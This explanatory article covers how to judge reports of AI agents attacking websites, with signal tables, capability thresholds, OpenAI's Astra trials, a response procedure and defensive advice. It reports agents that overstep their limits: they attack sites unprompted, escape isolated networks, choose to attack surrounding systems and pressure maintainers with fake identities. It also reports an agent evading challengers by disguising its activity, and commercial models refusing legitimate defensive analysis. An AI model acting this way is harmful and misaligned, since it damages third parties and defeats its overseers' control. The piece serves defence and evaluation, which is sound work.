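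The sceptics' reply is most convincing for Gemini's password guessing, where better passwords would have stopped the agents. It is also largely right about the Medicare portal, since a modern, well-maintained system might have blocked the agent, as the Department of Education's site apparently did. For Hugging Face, it explains why OpenAI let the attack happen but not how the agents were able to carry it out.

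The reply is also less reassuring about deliberate attacks. A company can fix careless deployment by restoring safeguards, limiting access and watching the alerts. Someone who directs an agent to attack doesn't want to do any of this, and will try to get around other people's safeguards, as GTG-1002 did.

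## Judging whether a new incident signals real danger

The next report of an AI agent attacking a website will probably mention thousands of requests, a well-known injection string and no confirmed damage. These details are poor evidence of how dangerous the agent is. Nine other signals are more informative, though most take more work to confirm.

### Signals of a serious attempt

| Signal | How to observe it | What can imitate it |
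|---|---|---|
| New vulnerability | The software's maker reproduces the flaw in a current version and has no earlier report of it | A published flaw that the target's owner hadn't patched, or a crash that nobody can exploit |
| Adaptation to replies | The agent's next input makes sense only in light of the last reply | A scanner with built-in branches, or a list of guesses in a lucky order |
| Steps joined into a chain | A later step uses something from an earlier one, such as a password | Unrelated probes in the same log |
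| A foothold kept after entry | The agent's access survives a restart or a changed password | A login that hasn't expired yet, or a leftover test file |
| Evasion of active defenders | The agent changes course when someone blocks or challenges it, and carries on | A target that nobody was watching |
| Success against a hardened target | Someone independent checks which patches and protections were in place that day | A famous owner, or a well-designed network with protections switched off |
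| Reliability | Fresh copies of the agent repeat the success from the same starting point | The best of many runs, or copies that share notes |
| Falling cost per success | Total spending, failures included, divided by successes on the same task | Cheaper tokens, an easier task or a headline about the fastest run |
| Little human help | A full log of what people told the agent after it started | A person who chose the target or threw out bad results |

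Outsiders can check adaptation more often than the other signals, because they need only the requests and replies in order. An agent has adapted if its next request would have been different had the reply been different. For example, it would suggest adaptation if a site returned an error that mentioned PostgreSQL, a database program, and the agent then sent a command that works only in PostgreSQL. The archived requests to the Department of Education contain nothing like that, and the agents could have chosen the values 0, −1, 99 and 999 in advance. Adaptation is better evidence when no standard tool would have made the same change, because sqlmap, a free tool for finding SQL injection, also identifies the database and adjusts its input.

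Behavior that looks like evasion can have another purpose. The agents in the September reports hid their origin by going through a web archive, but probably to reach pages that had blocked them. Evasion was clearer in the case of the agent that submitted malicious code to an open-source project during AISI's July tests. When someone publicly challenged its contribution, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity, according to AISI's incident report.

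A large rise in evasion scores in future tests would also be a warning sign, and a more worrying one than another success on a network without defenders. AISI, as quoted by Mathur, says a real attacker would still have to get in and then "avoid or outpace" any security team that was watching. GPT-6 Astra was much better than its predecessor at breaking into systems, but barely better at Irregular's evasion tasks.

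Agents can be compared by their cost per success, which is the cost of a run divided by the success rate. An agent that costs $50 a run and succeeds one time in ten costs $500 per success, while one that costs $150 a run and always succeeds costs $150. OpenAI reports that Astra's cost per success was about a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's. For this comparison, Irregular assumed the same price per token for both models, so a cut in token prices can't explain the difference.

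Volume, persistence and recognised attack strings are weak signs of real danger. Volume mostly reflects how many agents are running and how fast. The importance of the targets also adds little. News' *AI agents attempted to hack US and Canadian government websites, researchers say* (2026) lists the White House and the Departments of War and Justice among the sites that agents probed with aggressive tactics short of hacking, but an agent can request a page from the White House website as easily as from a local library's.

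Software can easily keep trying, so persistence alone is weak evidence of an agent's capability. According to TechRadar, agents guessed the names of downloadable files, and one tried exposed access keys on the Census Bureau's data service. These agents were persistent, but anyone who finds a key can try it. Persistence becomes informative when the agent's approach improves from one attempt to the next, because that shows adaptation.

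Recognised strings are also weak evidence about an agent's capability, because firewalls and investigators find them by already knowing what to look for. A log of blocked attacks therefore contains mostly old techniques, and the agent's best attempt might not appear in it.

The number of signals is a poor measure of danger because several of them tend to occur together. An agent that gets deep into a network, for example, has almost certainly also adapted its approach and chained steps together. A vendor-confirmed zero-day in current, well-protected software is also stronger evidence than five signals from a site that nobody has updated for ten years.

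### Schemes for grading human attackers

MITRE ATT&CK helps investigators describe how far an attack went, but it doesn't measure skill. Sending "or 1=1" to a search form and exploiting a zero-day in a company's web server can both count as "Exploit Public-Facing Application". An agent with very little skill may reach a late stage by guessing an administrator's password, while a secure target may stop a skilled agent early.

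*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research institute RAND, grades attackers by resources as well as skill, using five operational capacity (OC) levels. An OC1 operation is comparable to the work of a hobbyist with several days and up to $1,000. OC2 corresponds to one capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000, and OC3 to ten experienced people with several months and up to $1 million. OC5 corresponds to a top-priority operation by the most capable states, with about a thousand people and up to $1 billion.

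These levels fit AI agents badly because money, time and skill all rise together from one level to the next. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy range cost $168 and took less than a day. Those are OC1 resources, but a hobbyist with the same budget and no AI could hardly have done the same work. Agents' skills are also more uneven than a professional's. Astra finds zero-days in browsers but fails about half of Irregular's evasion tasks, so no single level describes it well.

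The scale is more useful for assessing how an agent changes what an organisation's expected human attackers can do. A company that defends against OC2 attackers should ask what they could do with a capable agent that has no safeguards. If their capability would be closer to OC3, the company needs better defences even though it faces the same attackers.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

AI developers grade the hacking ability of their models rather than that of attackers. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High model could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and a Critical model could create new ones.

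The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the definition of High as a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. Critical is a higher threshold, which a model meets by finding zero-days in many hardened systems without help or by carrying out a new kind of end-to-end attack on a hardened target.

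Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company can't release a model rated High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model rated Critical, it must also have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI cited internal tests and expert assessments as its reasons for not ruling out that rating. By 1 September, it had decided that Astra met the threshold.

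The best evidence comes from two long trials on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and common research tools, and let it run up to 64 subordinate agents. The experts could supervise for safety and check the results but weren't allowed to offer ideas.

In the first trial, Astra took 29 hours to find previously unknown flaws in a browser and combine them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. The experts then found that the browser build lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the second trial, Astra went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

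Other tests were consistent with this. Sandbox Bench, an internal OpenAI test, has 22 challenges on programs like those in the company's own systems. All but one of the flaws in it are zero-days. Astra solved 10 challenges and Sol solved one. OpenAI also reports that Astra found and used two unknown flaws during a benchmark meant to test known ones.

This is strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit zero-days in hardened software without human help. It is weaker evidence that Astra can do so in "many" systems, because the two main trials covered only one browser and one operating system. In Irregular's tests, Astra also had no successes against fully hardened targets and failed all seven Elite challenges. But seven independent failures would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to 35%, so these results conflict less with the evidence of Astra's capability than they appear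 to.

OpenAI decided to place Astra at Critical three months before AISI published the Zero Energy results. Those results are more relevant to the second condition, whole attacks, but they support it only partly because the router was faulty and there were no defenders. The decision was still reasonable, because rating Astra too low could have put it in criminals' hands with too little protection, while rating it too high meant spending too much on safeguards.

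### The nearest equivalents at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal threshold for hacking. It listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate, with examples such as finding new chains of zero-days, writing complex malware and running large intrusions that are hard to detect. Anthropic could therefore use its own judgment, but outsiders had no threshold to check a model against.

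The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had two cyber levels. A model reached one if someone could use it to fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with weak security, and the other if it cut the money or other resources needed for high-impact attacks to a tenth or less.

The level for opportunistic attacks matches the incidents of 2026 more closely than any of OpenAI's levels, because it doesn't require a hardened target. The Gemini agents that got into three companies with guessed or publicly listed passwords did part of what this level describes. An assessor using only OpenAI's levels might dismiss that incident, even though many organisations have weak passwords.

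### Whether the thresholds count failed attempts

A failed attempt on a public website doesn't count as evidence under any of these definitions that a model has reached a level. OpenAI didn't count even the successful intrusion at Hugging Face towards Astra's level, since Astra wasn't involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the intrusion and the evidence on Astra as two separate developments.

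A capability threshold should depend on directed tests, where testers know what the agent was trying to do. Failures in those tests count as evidence, and partial progress can be a useful warning. Google DeepMind's framework provides for early-warning tests, which are meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a capability threshold.

Failed attempts matter more to safeguards, because OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes the model acting against a real outside target without an authorised user's request, whether or not the attack works. OpenAI also used the Hugging Face intrusion as the basis for a test of propensity. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and let them either do the work or attack the surrounding systems. Sol chose to attack in 56% of tests with its production safeguards off, and Astra never did.

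The Department of Education attempt could have led to a similar test that used a blocked data service instead of an impossible exploit. A developer that dismisses such failures as harmless loses easily gathered information about when its agents attack.

### A procedure for the next report

1. Establish the facts. The eight on the earlier checklist are enough, and the confirmed outcome and the task matter most. If the target's owner hasn't looked at what the server returned, the attempt is unconfirmed and nobody should call it a failure yet.
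2. Find the cause of the failure. Secure targets, low effort, missing tools and active safeguards can all make a capable agent look weak. When the cause remains unknown, the failure should barely change anyone's estimate of the agent's skill.
3. Grade the technique, whatever the outcome. Four grades are enough: textbook, adapted to the target, a new flaw or a working chain, and a chain kept up against active defenders. Use the best step the agent completed, and note how much help it had.
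4. Look up the same model's results in controlled tests. Check the version, the tools and whether the safeguards were on. If the model is unknown, the developer's strongest released model gives a rough idea of what its technology could do, but the agent may have been running on something weaker or on something unreleased.
5. Rerun the task in isolation, in two ways. For propensity, keep the original instructions, tools and safeguards, and count how often the agent attacks. For capability, direct it to attack a copy of the target, with full elicitation and a series of harder flaws. The copy needs to be on a network with no way out, since some of the agents in the Epoch AI experiment found their way from a copy to the real site.
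6. Update the two judgments separately. A useful conclusion might read: "This agent sometimes attacks blocked sites without being asked, and we have learned almost nothing about how well it can hack."

A journalist or website owner can usually do the first three steps and part of the fourth. Only the developer or a specialist laboratory can do the rerun, so an outsider's conclusion should normally stay provisional. When the stakes are high, outsiders can ask the developer how often the agent attacked in the rerun and what was the hardest flaw it exploited when directed to attack.

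### Four cases

| Case | Technique | Capability | Propensity | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Education | Textbook | Almost no new evidence | Some evidence of unprompted attacks, at an unknown rate | Check the server's reply; rerun blocked lookups |
| Epoch AI | Textbook on the live site, more inventive around network restrictions | Moderate at least | High under pressure to finish an impossible task | Stop the runs; repeat them in isolation with permission to give up |
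| Rejected code contribution | A multi-step attack adapted to a person | Substantial, despite the failure | High in a permissive hacking test | Treat it as a near miss; warn maintainers and restrict internet access |
| Hugging Face | New flaws and a full chain | Strong, at least for a large group of agents | High with safeguards reduced | Full incident response; stop similar runs until someone has fixed the isolation |

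The technique used against the Department of Education would move up a grade if the server's log contained a database error followed by input tailored to that error. If the injection had returned extra rows, the department would have to deal with a successful intrusion, but the evidence of skill would hardly change.

For Epoch AI, the main uncertainty is how much the instructions contributed. A rerun could change them one at a time, first by giving the agent questions that have answers and then by telling it that it may stop. If the attacks disappeared in both cases, the developer would have a fairly narrow problem. If the agents kept attacking when they were free to stop, the case would be much more serious than it appears from the injections.

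The rejected code contribution deserves the highest grade of the three failures. The agent researched the project's maintainers and used several fake identities to press one of them to approve its code. It also tried to get people and their AI coding tools to run malicious code. AISI says that in several cases the agent came close to succeeding, and that the outcome depended on people being alert. With a slightly less careful reviewer, the same agent would have caused a breach.

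Claude Mythos 5's propensity to take unsanctioned actions is harder to judge. It took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and the other two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Ten runs were involved in total, so nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included an unsanctioned action, compared with one of Sol's 35. The gap is unlikely to be pure chance, but the runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules, though agents broke the rules in other runs where they had what they needed.

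The Hugging Face case shows why the fourth step should be applied carefully. Sol never solved Zero Energy, yet an agent running on Sol took over one of Hugging Face's servers while working alongside hundreds of agents that mostly ran on another model. Someone who had looked up only Sol's result on Zero Energy would have expected less. A controlled result applies to the target and conditions tested, and a model that fails alone on one network may succeed on another when it works with other agents.

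### False alarms and missed warnings

How sure someone needs to be before acting depends on the cost of the response. Let *p* be the chance that an incident is serious, *L* the loss if it is, *e* the share of that loss that a response would prevent, and *C* the cost of the response. Responding is worthwhile when

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*e* × *L*)

Suppose a serious intrusion would cost a website's owner £200,000 and an early response would prevent half of that loss. Checking the logs costs £500, so it is worth doing if the chance of a serious intrusion is above 0.5%. Taking the site offline for a week costs £40,000, so it is worth doing only if the chance is above 40%. With these invented figures, a report of a crude probe easily justifies checking the logs but doesn't come close to justifying the shutdown.

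Reports to the NCSC give some idea of how rare serious cases are. The centre received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in the year to August 2026, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. Of these, 337 needed its support and 80, or about 4% of the total, were nationally significant.

A screening rule that catches 90% of nationally significant attacks and wrongly flags 10% of other incidents would flag 72 serious cases and 175 others, so only 29% of its flags would be correct. Requiring a second, independent signal of the same quality would raise that to about 79%, but the number of serious cases missed would rise from 8 to about 15. The gain would be smaller in practice because real signals aren't fully independent.

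Far fewer than 4% of raw attack requests are serious, so the same rule would produce almost only false alarms. Analysts who get thousands of false alarms stop reading carefully. An organisation should therefore reserve strong reactions for the signals in the first table and handle recognised strings automatically.

False alarms in an AI company's own safeguards can disrupt legitimate work. OpenAI warns that the extra checks on Astra can slow or stop such work, including defensive security. Hugging Face had this problem in July, when commercial models refused to help it analyse the attack.

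Missing a warning can do much more harm than pausing a test unnecessarily, as OpenAI's handling of ExploitGym illustrates. On 27 June, staff let a run continue even though they knew its agents were exchanging messages through a package server. Stopping it would have wasted some computing time and perhaps delayed a benchmark. Two weeks later, agents that had made contact on the same kind of message board were inside Hugging Face's systems. The warning deserved a response even if most warnings like it come to nothing, because pausing a test does little harm and is easy to reverse.

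Laws are harder to reverse, as are public statements that AI can now break into anything. Both need evidence from controlled tests and confirmed intrusions, which is stronger than what failed probes alone can provide.

### What defenders should do either way

Website owners can improve their security without settling these questions first. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC's Peter Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. According to Help Net Security, he said the most important response was to reduce the opportunities open to any capable attacker, human or AI-assisted. Infosecurity Magazine reports him as saying that none of his advice is new, but that it is now more urgent. The advice has five main parts.

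- Reduce exposure. Organisations should disconnect services that don't need the internet, put others behind an identity system or company VPN, and know who owns each one. A public data service has to stay online, but its owner can keep confidential records out of the same database.
- Fix vulnerabilities within hours, not days. This protects against agents that exploit published flaws. It wouldn't have stopped the attack on OpenAI's package server, whose maker didn't know about the flaws.
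- Monitor continuously, and prepare to isolate and restore systems. When a flaw is unknown, this is the main protection left. Typical runs on Zero Energy would have left time to intervene, provided that somebody was on duty at night.
- Replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor, and until then assume that an attacker may already be inside. The old Medicare statistics portal, where Australian officials didn't notice the intrusion, may have been a system of this kind.
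- Strengthen the basics, with passkeys, protected administrator accounts, tested backups and practice at handling incidents. A passkey replaces the password with a cryptographic key stored on a device, so an agent has nothing to guess.

*Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities*, from New Zealand's NCSC, tells organisations to assume they will be compromised. It lists administrator login pages and old systems among the first things to take off the internet.

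This advice applies whether agents stay as mediocre as their crude attempts or improve as fast as the tests suggest. Mediocre agents will still find guessable passwords and forgotten servers, and good monitoring and backups will still reduce the losses if more capable agents attack. ITPro reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through four familiar routes: public-facing applications, phishing, misused accounts and remote services. Securing these routes better is therefore worthwhile even if no AI agent ever attacks.

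Patching within hours is the hardest part for a small organisation, because updates sometimes break things and somebody has to be available to install them. A library or town council may do better to pay a hosting company that patches for all its customers. AI may also help. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes work with the NCSC on using it to harden systems, investigate alerts and automate the response.

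Owners of public data can also offer a reliable bulk download, which would give many agents and people the data they want. At three of the five targets in the September reports, the agents started probing after ordinary requests returned errors. A bulk download might remove the obstacle that led them to attack, though it won't stop a criminal.

Companies and laboratories that run agents can do more, because they control both the agent and its surroundings. After its own incident, AISI decided to require testers to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. It is also adding checks that each task can be solved within the rules, and monitoring that can block an agent during a test. In July, AISI's staff learned of the attack on the open-source project only because a general security alarm picked up unusual traffic, up to three days after the agents' unsanctioned activity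 began.
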